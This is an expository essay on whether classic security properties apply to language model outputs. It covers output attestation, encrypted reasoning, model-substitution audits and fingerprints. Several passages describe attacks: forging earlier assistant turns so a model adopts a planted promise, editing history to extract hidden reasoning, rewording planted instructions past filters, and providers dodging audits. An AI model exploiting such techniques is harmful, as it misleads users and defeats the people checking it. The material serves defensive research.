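# Do classic information security properties transfer to the outputs of language models?

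## What do the classic security properties promise, and what do they assume?

Information security is the practice of protecting data, and the computers that hold it, from being read, changed or blocked, whether by accident or by someone without permission. Practitioners divide this work into confidentiality, integrity and availability, which textbooks call the CIA triad, and usually add authentication, non-repudiation and provenance. All six properties were developed for data that somebody had stored or sent, such as a payroll file or a bank transfer.

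A language model is a program that takes in text and returns more text, its output, which it generates anew on each run. Companies now offer such models to customers and patients, and people who wonder whether they can rely on a model's output tend to use terms from information security. They ask whether the output has integrity, where it came from and whether the company can deny it later. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what developers and users intend while behaving well, ask related questions about honesty, faithfulness to instructions, accountability and helpfulness. Whether the security terms keep an exact meaning for generated text depends on what they originally meant.

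### The definitions

Many American standards start from federal law. Title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Public Printing and Documents*, defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction" and availability as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". Confidentiality means respecting authorised limits on who may see the information. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (Ross and Swanson, 2004), usually cited as FIPS 199, sets out a scheme in which agencies rate how much harm a failure of each of these three properties would do. It describes a failure of availability as "the disruption of access to or use of information" (reproduced in InterPARES Trust, *NIST FIPS 199 2004*). Unlike confidentiality, the other properties bear on whether a reader can rely on a text.

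Congress put non-repudiation and authenticity under integrity, which "includes ensuring information nonrepudiation and authenticity", so the law does not cleanly separate these properties. A November 2002 version, which survives in an older edition of the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents*, listed authentication as a fourth property, meaning the use of digital credentials to establish who a user is. Even that version kept authenticity under integrity. A parallel section, printed in the U.S. Code (2011) with only the other three properties, took precedence over it. In December 2014 Congress repealed both sections and kept the three-property wording.

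The overlap has a technical reason. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for internet engineers also known as RFC 4949, points out that nobody can verify where a message came from if someone may have altered it on the way. Every authentication service therefore depends on an integrity service.

Shirey's glossary defines data integrity as the property that data has not been changed, destroyed or lost, whether by accident or without permission. This property concerns whether the values stayed constant. Shirey uses a separate term, "correctness integrity", for the accuracy of what the values represent, but describes it as neither well known nor precisely defined. Whether "integrity" should cover accuracy is unsettled. An integrity service can detect and report a change but cannot prevent one, and its mechanism limits which changes it can detect. For example,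 a single parity bit catches an odd number of flipped bits but misses an even number.

Authentication means verifying a claim that something has a certain attribute, usually an identity. Someone presents the claimed value, such as a username, and then evidence that ties it to them. Engineers distinguish between checking who is at the other end of a live connection and checking the source of a piece of data, which may be years old. For a saved output, the second check applies. It is called data origin authentication, "the corroboration that the source of data received is as claimed". Shirey asks writers not to use "authenticate" for proving that a fact is true.

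The statutory definition does not include provenance. In ordinary use, provenance means the origin of a piece of data and the history of what people and programs did to it afterwards. Data origin authentication covers the origin. Establishing the history is harder because it requires a record of every step, which a single check at the end cannot supply.

The name "non-repudiation" overstates what the service does. As Shirey notes, it leaves evidence that a third party can examine if someone denies an action, but it does not prevent the denial. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Non-repudiation* (2020), the international standard on the subject, describes the goal as producing and keeping evidence about "a claimed event or action" to settle disputes over whether it happened. The standard calls the entity responsible for the action the "evidence subject". It treats proof of origin and proof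 of delivery as separate services. Evidence that a company sent a letter, for example, does not show that the customer received it. The standard does not cover arbitration of the dispute itself, and it adds that non-repudiation can exist only under a defined security policy for a particular application and its legal setting.

The official sources disagree on how to define availability. Shirey defines it as being accessible or usable on demand by an authorised party "according to performance specifications for the system". Shirey also tells writers not to define it as timely, reliable access, because reliability is a different property, but the statute's wording is very close to that. The difference matters because, under Shirey's definition, a slow or narrow service that meets its own specification counts as fully available.

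### Hashes, message authentication codes and signatures

Integrity, authentication and non-repudiation rely mainly on three cryptographic tools. Suppose an insurer emails a customer a letter explaining what a home policy covers.

A hash function turns the letter, whatever its length, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which the US standards agency NIST approves, produces 256 bits. Changing one comma changes the hash unpredictably. For security, it must also be infeasible to work back from a hash to a text that produces it, or to find a second text with the same hash. Shirey estimates that, for an *n*-bit hash, brute force takes about 2ⁿ attempts to match a given letter's hash and about 2^(n/2) to find any two texts with the same hash. For SHA-256, that means 2²⁵⁶ and 2¹²⁸ attempts. If the customer recorded the letter's hash on the day it arrived, comparing hashes will reveal any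 later edit. But computing a hash requires no secret, so someone who swaps the letter in transit can compute a new hash for the substitute, and a customer who receives the two together cannot tell from them who sent them.

A message authentication code adds the secret. The insurer and the customer agree on a key *K* beforehand. In the common construction, HMAC, which Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, specify for NIST, the sender computes a tag *T* from the key and the message *M*:

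$$T = H\big((K_0 \oplus \mathrm{opad}) \,\|\, H((K_0 \oplus \mathrm{ipad}) \,\|\, M)\big)$$

Here *H* is a hash function, *K*₀ is the key adjusted to a set length, ipad and opad are fixed padding patterns, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, and ‖ joins strings end to end. The customer repeats the computation and compares tags. A match shows that someone who knows *K* made the tag for exactly this message. The customer knows they didn't make it themselves, so the insurer must have.

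A judge cannot take that last step, because both parties hold *K*. The customer could have written a more generous letter and tagged it, and the insurer could accuse the customer of having done so. Sönmez Turan and Brandão describe the assurance as "not transferable to third parties". BSI's *Financial services requirements for message authentication using symmetric techniques* similarly warns banks that shared-key protection does not guard against internal fraud. Shared keys can still provide proof to a judge if the parties bring in a neutral authority they both trust, as in ISO/IEC's *Information technology -- Security techniques -- Non-repudiation* (2010). The authority usually has to be online.

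A digital signature doesn't need such a referee, because the two sides share no secret. The insurer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. It hashes the letter and transforms the hash with the private key. Only the holder of the private key can produce the resulting signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. The recipient can therefore show it to an outsider as evidence of who signed. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) calls this non-repudiation.

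A signature provides limited evidence. NIST's *Digital Signatures* overview lists two assurances: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. Neither concerns whether the letter describes the policy correctly. The evidence also depends on how well the insurer controls its key, since an insurer can always say that a thief had it. Shirey separates technical non-repudiation, the assurance that a given private key made a given signature, from legal non-repudiation, which depends on how well one can establish who controlled the key.

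The US Government Publishing Office signs the files in which it publishes the US Code, and attests in each that the document has not been altered since the Office released it. The older file of the statute, which lists authentication as a fourth property, carries such an attestation dated October 1, 2014. Congress repealed the section eleven weeks later. The attestation is still correct, because the text is exactly what the Office published, but the text is no longer the law.

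### Four assumptions

The definitions differ in wording but assume the same four things. The first is a reference object to compare the data with. The second is an accountable party, meaning a person or organisation that authorised, sent or runs the thing in question. The third is an adversary or a fault to guard against. The statute covers unauthorised access and modification, and Shirey adds accidents. The fourth is that somebody can run a check. No standard lists the four together in this form, so the list is an interpretation of the definitions, though a reasonable one.

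| Property | Reference object | Accountable party | Adversary or fault | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The data as it stood when someone stored or sent it | Whoever may authorise changes | An intruder who edits the data, or a disk error | Recompute the hash or tag, or verify the signature |
| Authentication | The claimed identity and the key tied to it | The holder of the key | An impostor | Verify the tag or signature |
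| Provenance | The record of origin and later steps | Whoever made each entry | Someone who forges, strips or loses the record | Follow the entries back to the source |
| Non-repudiation | The disputed act, as the evidence records it | The evidence subject | A party who denies a real act or alleges a false one | A third party verifies the evidence |
| Availability | The service's specification | The operator | An attacker who floods the system, or a breakdown | Measure the service against the specification |

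The insurer's signed letter easily meets all four conditions. The insurer has the original on file, the company answers for what it sends, the threat is a forger or a garbled transmission, and any court can verify the signature. Some rows of the table fit the conditions more loosely. A provenance check works only if every party along the way kept honest records, and the statutory definition of availability includes no specification, so "timely and reliable" is open to dispute. Still, the same four questions can be asked about any claim that a piece of text is secure in some respect: what the text is compared with, who answers for it, whom or what it is protected against, and who can check.

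### How a model produces text

Generated text makes trouble for the first of those questions straight away. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The operator sets the temperature τ. The lower it is, the more the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring tokens. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and starts again. To take invented figures, the probabilities after the words "Damage from a burst pipe is" might be 70% for "covered", 20% for "usually" and 4% for "not", with the rest spread over other tokens. Each token drawn becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different draw can change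 the rest of the answer.

Long answers rarely repeat word for word, even when the model strongly favours one token at each step. If the leading token has a 95% probability at each of 100 positions, the chance of picking it every time is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

An operator can remove random choice by always picking the most probable token, but small differences between runs remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add in different orders, and the same chip may change its order when it handles a different number of requests at once. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is picked, and the texts can differ from that point on. An operator who keeps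 the software, hardware, grouping of requests and random seed fixed can often get the same text twice, but a customer using a browser controls none of these.

The original of the insurer's letter was a file that existed on the insurer's computer before the letter was sent, but a model's answer has no original before the model generates it. If a second run gives different words, that isn't a sign of tampering, because both texts are legitimate outputs of the same system on the same prompt. A reference text exists only once the model has generated it, and it lasts only if someone records it then. Otherwise, the answer has to be compared with something else, such as the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that it uses to compute its scores), the instructions and documents in its input, or the facts.

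### A burst pipe

Suppose the same insurer puts an assistant on its website. A second company, the provider, makes and serves the underlying model. The insurer is the deployer, the organisation that builds the model into a product, and the customer is the user. The customer asks about a burst pipe, and the assistant replies that the policy covers the damage. The customer copies the reply into a file and hires a plumber. Weeks later, the insurer rejects the claim.

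Whether anyone altered the saved text, whether it is true, and who wrote it are separate questions. A reply that nobody altered can be false, and the customer could have written a true reply themselves.

- Did anyone change the text after the model produced it? The customer has a reason to improve the wording. The insurer may hold a log of the conversation, and has reasons of its own.
- Which model produced it? The insurer may advertise one model while the provider serves another, or a member of staff may have typed the reply. (A watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's word choices, is one proposed way to show that text came from a machine.)
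- Is it true? The policy document is the obvious thing to compare it with, and a signature on the reply would not help.
- What shaped it? The candidates include the policy document, the insurer's instructions to the assistant, the way the customer put the question, and any web page that the assistant read along the way.
- Can the customer prove to an ombudsman that the assistant gave this reply, and can the insurer credibly deny it? The provider, the insurer and the customer each had a hand in the exchange, so it is not obvious who the evidence subject would be.
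- What if the assistant had refused to discuss coverage? The website was up and the refusal would have arrived within a second or two, so the insurer's uptime figures would record a working service, and the customer would still not know whether to call the plumber.

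## Can a reader check that an output was not changed after it was generated?

The assistant's reply is a string of characters, so hashes and signatures work on it exactly as they work on the insurer's letter. If somebody signs or records the reply straight away, later copies can be checked against it, however random the sampling was. Integrity in the narrow sense, meaning that nobody has changed the data without authorisation, therefore transfers to generated text almost completely. The remaining practical questions are who signs, what exactly the signature covers, and what happens when text arrives in pieces or passes through several companies' servers.

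### Signing a reply

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) addresses these points for hosted models. Software normally reaches such a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send another a request and receive a response. AEX, short for Attestation Extension, adds one field to the response and leaves the existing contents of both messages unchanged. The field holds an attestation, which here means a signed statement that the output belongs to the request. AEX uses only standard cryptography.

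Requests and responses use JSON, a text format made of named fields. Two programs can write the same JSON object with its fields in a different order, or write 1 as 1.0, and the hashes would then differ. Both sides therefore convert the object to a canonical form, a single spelling set by a public standard, before hashing it.

The next step is to hash the canonical request with SHA-256, which gives a value *r*. The client, the program that sent the request, can add a nonce, a random value used once. The nonce makes it harder for an outsider to guess a short request from its hash, and it helps the client notice when someone resends an old attestation. The client also chooses which fields the hash covers, because some servers add harmless fields in transit, such as a tracking number.

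If the response arrives in one piece, the signer hashes its canonical form too. Chat products usually stream their answers in chunks of a few words, and for these AEX builds a chain. Leaving out some fixed labels and separators, the calculation is

$$c_0 = H(r \,\|\, e), \qquad c_i = H\big(c_{i-1} \,\|\, H(i \,\|\, C_i)\big)$$

where *H* is SHA-256, *C*ᵢ is the *i*-th chunk in canonical form, and *e* is the hash of the request after any authorised rewriting (the same as *r* if there was none). Each value depends on every chunk before it, so the last one, *c*ₙ, fixes the words, their order, the number of chunks and the request they answer. The signer, whom Guan calls the issuer, puts *r* and *c*ₙ into the attestation and signs it with a private key. The client recomputes both hashes from what it sent and received, fetches the issuer's public key, verifies the signature and compares.

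Suppose the assistant told the customer that the damage is "not covered", and the customer deletes "not" from the saved response. The hash of the edited response no longer matches the one in the attestation, so the checking software reports tampering. The customer can't create a valid attestation for the edited response without the issuer's private key. If the provider holds that key, the insurer can't add a "not" to a response in its own log without detection either.

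Cutting the stream short is a less obvious edit. Suppose the full reply is "Damage from a burst pipe is covered unless the house stood empty for over thirty days", but the stream stops after "covered". Every word the customer received is genuine, and a separate signature on each chunk would verify, yet the meaning has changed. AEX requires an attestation on the last chunk, so the software reports that the answer was truncated. Issuers can also sign checkpoints along the way, so that the software can show the customer that the first part is genuine and the rest is missing.

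The link to the request matters for a similar reason. Someone could take the assistant's real reply to a question about a kitchen fire, "Yes, that is covered," and put it under a question about a pipe. A signature on the reply alone would still be valid. If the attestation includes *r*, the software finds that the request doesn't match.

None of this helps the customer who copied a few sentences from a web page into a file, because the hash of that file does not match the hash of the full response. The customer would need the full response and its attestation, and the insurer's website would have to provide both.

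### Companies in the middle

The insurer's server adds instructions, and perhaps the policy document, to the customer's question before it reaches the model. A gateway that relays messages between the insurer and the provider may also fill in default settings or black out personal details in the reply. These changes are legitimate, but any of them would make a plain comparison of hashes fail.

Guan uses signed receipts to record changes made by intermediaries. Every intermediary that rewrites a request signs a receipt containing the hashes from before and after the change and, where useful, a label for the rule it applied. The first receipt must start with the hash of what the customer's browser sent, each later receipt must start with the final hash in the previous one, and the last must end with the hash of the rewritten request that the issuer attests. On the way back, the provider signs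 the hash of the original output, and every gateway that alters the output adds its own receipt.

The customer can verify the whole chain without seeing the texts in between, so the insurer can keep its instructions private. But if the insurer's gateway changes "is covered" to "may be covered" and signs a receipt, the chain still passes verification. The customer learns that a named company changed the output, but not what the change was or whether it was fair. Rewriting also rules out checkpoints, because the customer no longer receives the chunks that the provider signed and so cannot verify any of the answer until all of it has arrived.

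AEX is a prototype that Guan built in TypeScript and ran on a single machine, with a simulated provider instead of a real language model. It passed all 60 automated tests. In five scenarios of 20 runs each, the median time to check an answer ranged from about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, so computing time is unlikely to keep companies from adopting something like it. A wider rollout would still need shared test cases, independent implementations and agreement on whose keys to trust.

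Guan is unusually explicit about what a valid attestation does not prove:

- The output is true, which no signature shows.
- The model saw no hidden prompt. The provider may have added instructions or documents that appear in no receipt.
- A particular set of weights produced the text. That takes separate tests of model identity, or evidence from the hardware.
- The issuer is honest. If it isn't, the attestation shows only that this issuer signed this pairing of request and output.

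A signature check detects only changes made after the text was signed. If a provider edits the model's output before signing it, the hashes will not reveal the edit. The reader has to trust the provider not to have changed the text between generation and signing, however short that interval is.

### What providers use now

The large providers already attach cryptographic checks to one part of a model's output, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. A provider often keeps no copy of the conversation between requests, so the client's software sends the whole exchange back each time, including the reasoning. The provider wants the model to continue from its earlier reasoning without letting the client read or alter it.

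Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes a check of this kind for reasoning generated by the company's Claude models. Each block of reasoning has a "signature" field that holds the full reasoning in encrypted form. When the client returns the block, Anthropic's servers use this field to verify that Claude generated it. Any readable text in the block is only a summary written by a different model, and on the newest models the API omits even the summary unless the client asks for it. A person who reads the summary cannot compare it with the encrypted reasoning.

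The reasoning field's name is misleading. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), a post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, reports that the field appears to contain authenticated encryption rather than a digital signature, and that the servers rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered blocks that had been moved to other conversations. Like a message authentication code, authenticated encryption uses a secret key, so nobody without the key can run the check. The field protects the provider against its own clients, whereas AEX would protect a reader against intermediary companies.

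Under rules Anthropic has since introduced, described in *Preserved thinking*, a reasoning block is valid only if the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), the list of tools and every earlier message are the same as when Claude generated it. If any of them has changed, the server either returns an error or, if the client has chosen this option, drops the block and lets Claude answer without it. The rule covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on several other recent models. In a support article of the same title, Anthropic says the rule is meant to prevent distillation, the practice of training a rival model on another model's outputs. Users could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. Anthropic concedes that legitimate software also rewrites earlier turns, for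 instance to shorten a long conversation.

The rule protects the reasoning more than the conversation. If a client edits an old message, deletes every reasoning block after it, and sends the rest, Claude will answer from the edited history.

Google and OpenAI have comparable mechanisms. Google's *Thought signatures* describes encrypted signatures for its Gemini 3 models. If the model has called an outside tool during the current turn, the client must return the signatures or the request fails. For plain text, Google only recommends returning them, and it documents a way to skip the check for history that comes from another model. OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning for clients to send back in conversations it doesn't store. In all three systems the provider does the checking, and none gives the customer with the burst pipe a way to verify the answer on the screen.

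### Why a model can't vouch for its own history

Providers need such checks because a model keeps no memory of generating earlier turns, so it can't determine on its own whether it wrote them. Each request gives the model one long text in which labels mark some passages as the user's and others as the assistant's, and whoever controls the client's software can write both kinds. If somebody inserts an earlier turn in which the assistant promises that the insurer will pay for any burst pipe, and then asks how much the insurer will pay, the model treats the promise as its own earlier output.

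Better training can't make a model fully able to distinguish its own replies from forged ones. If a forger types the same words that the model generated, the two inputs are identical token for token, so the model computes the same probabilities for whatever comes next. It can only detect text that it would have been unlikely to write.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how well models can tell whether text attributed to them is their own. They collected simple preference questions, such as indie games or blockbusters, that a model answered the same way across seven rephrasings. Then they inserted text in the model's name that leaned towards the opposite answer, and asked the model whether its earlier words were its own. Claude Opus 4.5, several versions older than today's Opus 5.5, never flagged a genuine text but caught only 9%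 to 35% of the forgeries. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of forgeries it caught and the share of genuine texts it cleared, was 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the most favourable prompting, it caught 95% of the forgeries placed in its reasoning, so it can detect them, but this ability depends partly on traces left by careless forgery. In another test, the model pointed to hidden formatting tags that the researchers' software had left in the transcripts, and its verdicts changed substantially once they removed the tags.

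*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, 2026) tested defences for stored conversations on three families of models. Fixed checks on the stored text, run outside the model, detected all 126 alterations for each model and raised no false alarms. Filters that judged the wording of planted instructions stopped every instruction with a recognisable form, but 47.7% to 49.5% got through after rewording, about as many as in the control condition. Giovanny advises developers to authenticate the history they store. A message authentication code is enough, because the company that writes the record also checks it and doesn't need to prove to outsiders that it is unchanged.

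### When the cryptography weakens

AEX requires issuers to support Ed25519, a signature scheme based on elliptic curves. Anyone who learned to work out an issuer's private key from its public key could sign any text in the issuer's name and backdate it. Readers could then no longer use old attestations to tell real replies from forgeries, which matters for insurance disputes that take years. In what Green calls "a historic transition" (quoted in Willison, 2026), engineers are already replacing elliptic-curve schemes and RSA, another older family, with post-quantum algorithms, which use different mathematical problems to withstand quantum computers.

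The switch to post-quantum cryptography became more urgent in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so readers cannot tell from it whether Ed25519 is affected. According to the companies, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, which they had expected to take several years. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and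 Microsoft, had already backed the US government's call for a faster switch.

Signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers can also prove weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on one such scheme, HAWK, that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. The attack significantly weakens HAWK, though no production system was at risk. An issuer that wants its records to last should therefore expect to change algorithms more than once. AEX attestations name the algorithm they use, so an issuer can switch to another for new replies. An archive would have to re-sign the records of old replies under a sound scheme before the original one fails, because afterwards nobody could tell which records were genuine.

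### The alignment reading

Narrow integrity mostly serves accountability, rather than the other goals of alignment. Someone investigating a harmful answer needs to know that the transcript matches what the user saw, and a signature made when the answer was generated is better evidence than a log the company could have edited later. The same protection can hinder safety research. Wang and colleagues note that testers often write words into a model's earlier turns to see whether it will continue bad behaviour that it seems to have begun. Recent Claude models do not accept requests in which the client has written the start of the answer, and the rules on preserved thinking require testers to discard reasoning when they edit the history. These restrictions may make some of these tests harder for outside researchers to run.

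The check can show that a reply is unchanged, but it does not test whether the reply was honest or helpful. If the assistant tells the customer that the policy covers the burst pipe when the policy excludes it, an attestation on that reply will still verify, today and in ten years.

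## Can a user check which model produced an output?

An attestation of the kind Guan proposes identifies the company that signed a reply, but not the model that the company ran. When the insurer's software requests a named model from a provider, the response usually includes a field that repeats the name, but whoever runs the server fills in that field. The encrypted connection authenticates only the server. Authenticating the model would require evidence that the named model produced the reply, and the buyer has only the provider's claim that it did.

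Sellers have a motive to make false claims, because smaller models cost less to run. So do quantised models, in which someone has rounded the weights to fewer bits. Model substitution means serving a different or degraded model under the name of the advertised one. (A company that openly routes some requests to a weaker model makes no false claim.)

### Asking the model its name

A user can ask a model which model it is, but the answer may be wrong because a language model has no built-in record of its own name. It answers with whatever words its training made likely. The web has many conversations with a few famous assistants, so a lesser-known model may learn to give one of their names. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) catalogues models that claim to be another model or name the wrong developer. *STEMMA* (2026) tested models with adversarial prompts, and most of the models that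 claimed another developer named a large one such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A correct name is also weak evidence of which model produced an output. A reseller can add "You are Claude Opus 5" to a cheaper model's system prompt, and that model will usually output the name when asked what it is.

### What audits have found

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) audited 31 commercial endpoints, each an address at which a company serves one model. Nine companies ran the endpoints, which all served versions of Llama. Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, the researchers could run the real model themselves and compare the outputs. They accepted a match with either the full-precision model or the common 16-bit version, but 11 of the 31 endpoints matched neither.

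The 11 endpoints that deviated did not necessarily serve a different model, since heavier quantisation, a watermark or a badly implemented sampling setting would also change the outputs. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, but their samples were less varied than the reference samples, as a lower temperature would make them. Still, some deviations were as large as the gap between two unrelated models, and only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that alters outputs. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

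Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers do not sell it. Starting from the published code of papers at two 2024 conferences, they found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. They then tested eight models on each of three services. A fingerprinting tool called LLMmap sent crafted questions to each endpoint and identified the known model whose answers were most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), this was not the model advertised. For example, the endpoints that two services advertised as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4, a small open model.

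The percentage covers 24 endpoints at three popular services, so it is not an estimate for all 17. Not every mismatch looks like cost-cutting, because in two cases the apparent substitute is the more expensive model. One service's GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. Some mismatches may be errors by the tool, although it wrongly flagged only 3% of honest cases when the researchers tested it on endpoints they had set up themselves.

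In a later audit of more recent models, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 relays, companies that pass requests on to a model provider. They asked factual questions that the genuine models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, and compared the answers with official ones collected at about the same time. Seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, the result changed for 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model, so passing the test once is weak evidence about a relay's service a month later.

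### Comparing outputs with a reference

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt rarely give the same text, so an auditor cannot just compare one answer with another. The auditor can instead compare how often each system produces each kind of answer.

In model equality testing, the method that Gao and colleagues used for their audit, the auditor collects several completions of the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service. A function *k* counts the positions at which two completions of one prompt have the same character. Leaving out a scaling factor, the test computes

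$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

where *a* and *a′* come from the trusted copy, *b* and *b′* come from the service, and 𝔼 is the average. To take invented figures, suppose that two completions from the same source agree at 12 positions on average. If completions from different sources also agree at 12, then *D* = 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they agree at only 9, then *D* = 6. To see whether 6 could be luck, the auditor shuffles the completions between the two piles many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large.

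In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantised or watermarked models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt. An audit of one commercial endpoint cost less than a dollar per set of prompts.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, gets by with much shorter answers. Language models are bad at being random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, each model returns to its own favourites, and those habits work as a fingerprint. Bruckner put ten such questions, including a coin flip and a random animal, to 165 models in four languages in July 2026. Collecting all the data cost $34.44. To compare two sets of answers, with frequencies *p* and *q*, he used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

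$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \tfrac12(p_i+q_i)$$

This measure is 0 if the answer frequencies are identical and 1 if the two models never give the same answer. An auditor averages it over the questions and rejects the service if the average exceeds a threshold. At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of substitutes.

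At that error rate, if one endpoint in ten were dishonest, an auditor who tested 100 would catch about nine of the ten dishonest endpoints and wrongly flag six or seven honest ones, so about four in ten flags would be false. Bruckner's genuine cases were also easy, because he split one model's answers into two halves and compared them. When he compared the same model at different providers, 10 of 34 pairs differed by more than his range for different models. The test cannot show whether those providers had substituted a model or configured it differently.

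### When an honest service fails

A provider can change a model's outputs without changing its weights by switching reasoning on or off, adding a system prompt or adjusting the temperature. A test that compares outputs with those from one reference configuration will detect these changes. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that even minor configuration changes could make their test reject the correct model.

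Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, measured this problem for coding agents, which use a model to write and run code. They served the open model Qwen3.5-27B honestly in nine ordinary configurations and applied six published tests. Every test wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration. Model equality testing and two others flagged it in every audit when reasoning was switched off. *KBF* (2026), which identifies a model by facts near the edge of its knowledge, flagged it in 67.5% of audits of one configuration with reasoning on.

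Collecting more data makes this worse, because the outputs do differ from the reference and a larger sample makes the test more likely to detect the difference. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with the default configuration alone, using evidence from the agent's work, the average rate of false accusations rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they quadrupled the number of tasks.

Loosening the threshold does not help either, because a threshold loose enough to accept legitimate changes to a service can also accept altered weights. On the team's scale of behavioural difference, services in three legitimate configurations were 4.6 to 13.5 units from the default, while three altered versions of the weights were only 1.7 to 3.1 units away.

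CertClaim therefore includes the provider's authorised configurations in the claim under test, and the auditor collects reference data for each one. The service passes if a single authorised configuration explains all the evidence, but not if different kinds of evidence require different configurations. For Qwen3.5-27B, this cut false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%, and across eight models the method still separated substitutes from honest services almost perfectly. However, it depends on an agreed list of configurations, and a longer list makes it easier for a provider to hide a substitute.

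A cheat can also substitute only some of the time. Researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* (2026) for a provider that sends, say, one request in ten to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising it finds each returned response:

$$u(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise at token *t* (the negative logarithm of its probability), *H*ₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance that the model would predict for that surprise, and *T* is the temperature. A typical response scores near zero. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the auditor picks the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. Responses from another model still have outlying scores after this adjustment. The auditor counts the scores above 3 and compares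 the count with those from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

With 200 requests, API-TAIL flagged no endpoint that served the advertised model more than 6.9% of the time. When another model produced one in ten responses, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But under ordinary user settings, it never detected the previous Qwen release, as served by its developer, at that rate. Even when that model produced a quarter of the responses, API-TAIL raised an alarm only 7% of the time.

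API-TAIL needs the advertised model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed model. Most other tests can use answers from the official service as their reference. That works for checking a reseller, but the official service itself can be checked only against its own past behaviour. Providers can also try to recognise the auditor's questions and send only those to the real model. Bruckner counters this by drawing from an endless supply of everyday questions, which look like normal traffic. Wu and colleagues cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, so a fixed set of questions will not stay reliable for long.

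All these tests assess a service over dozens or hundreds of requests. The insurer could run them on its provider, but the customer would learn little from them about the one reply on burst pipes, which may have been among the requests sent to another model. A cooperative provider could mark each reply. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting such marks in the summaries of a model's reasoning. If a separate model writes the summary, however, the mark does not authenticate the answer.

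### Ellipse signatures

A model's probabilities contain more information about its identity than its words do. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses an unplanned geometric pattern in the probabilities of almost every current model to identify models.

Just before a model scores the possible next tokens, it holds a list *x* of *d* numbers, often several thousand. It normalises the list, which means dividing it by its own length, and then turns it into one score per token. In simplified form,

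$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}, \qquad z = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta)$$

where *W*, γ and β are fixed weights and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Because every normalised list has length 1, it lies on a sphere in *d* dimensions. Multiplying by fixed weights stretches and rotates the sphere, and adding β shifts it, so the scores *z* always lie on an ellipse (strictly, an ellipsoid). Each model has its own *W*, γ and β, and so its own ellipse.

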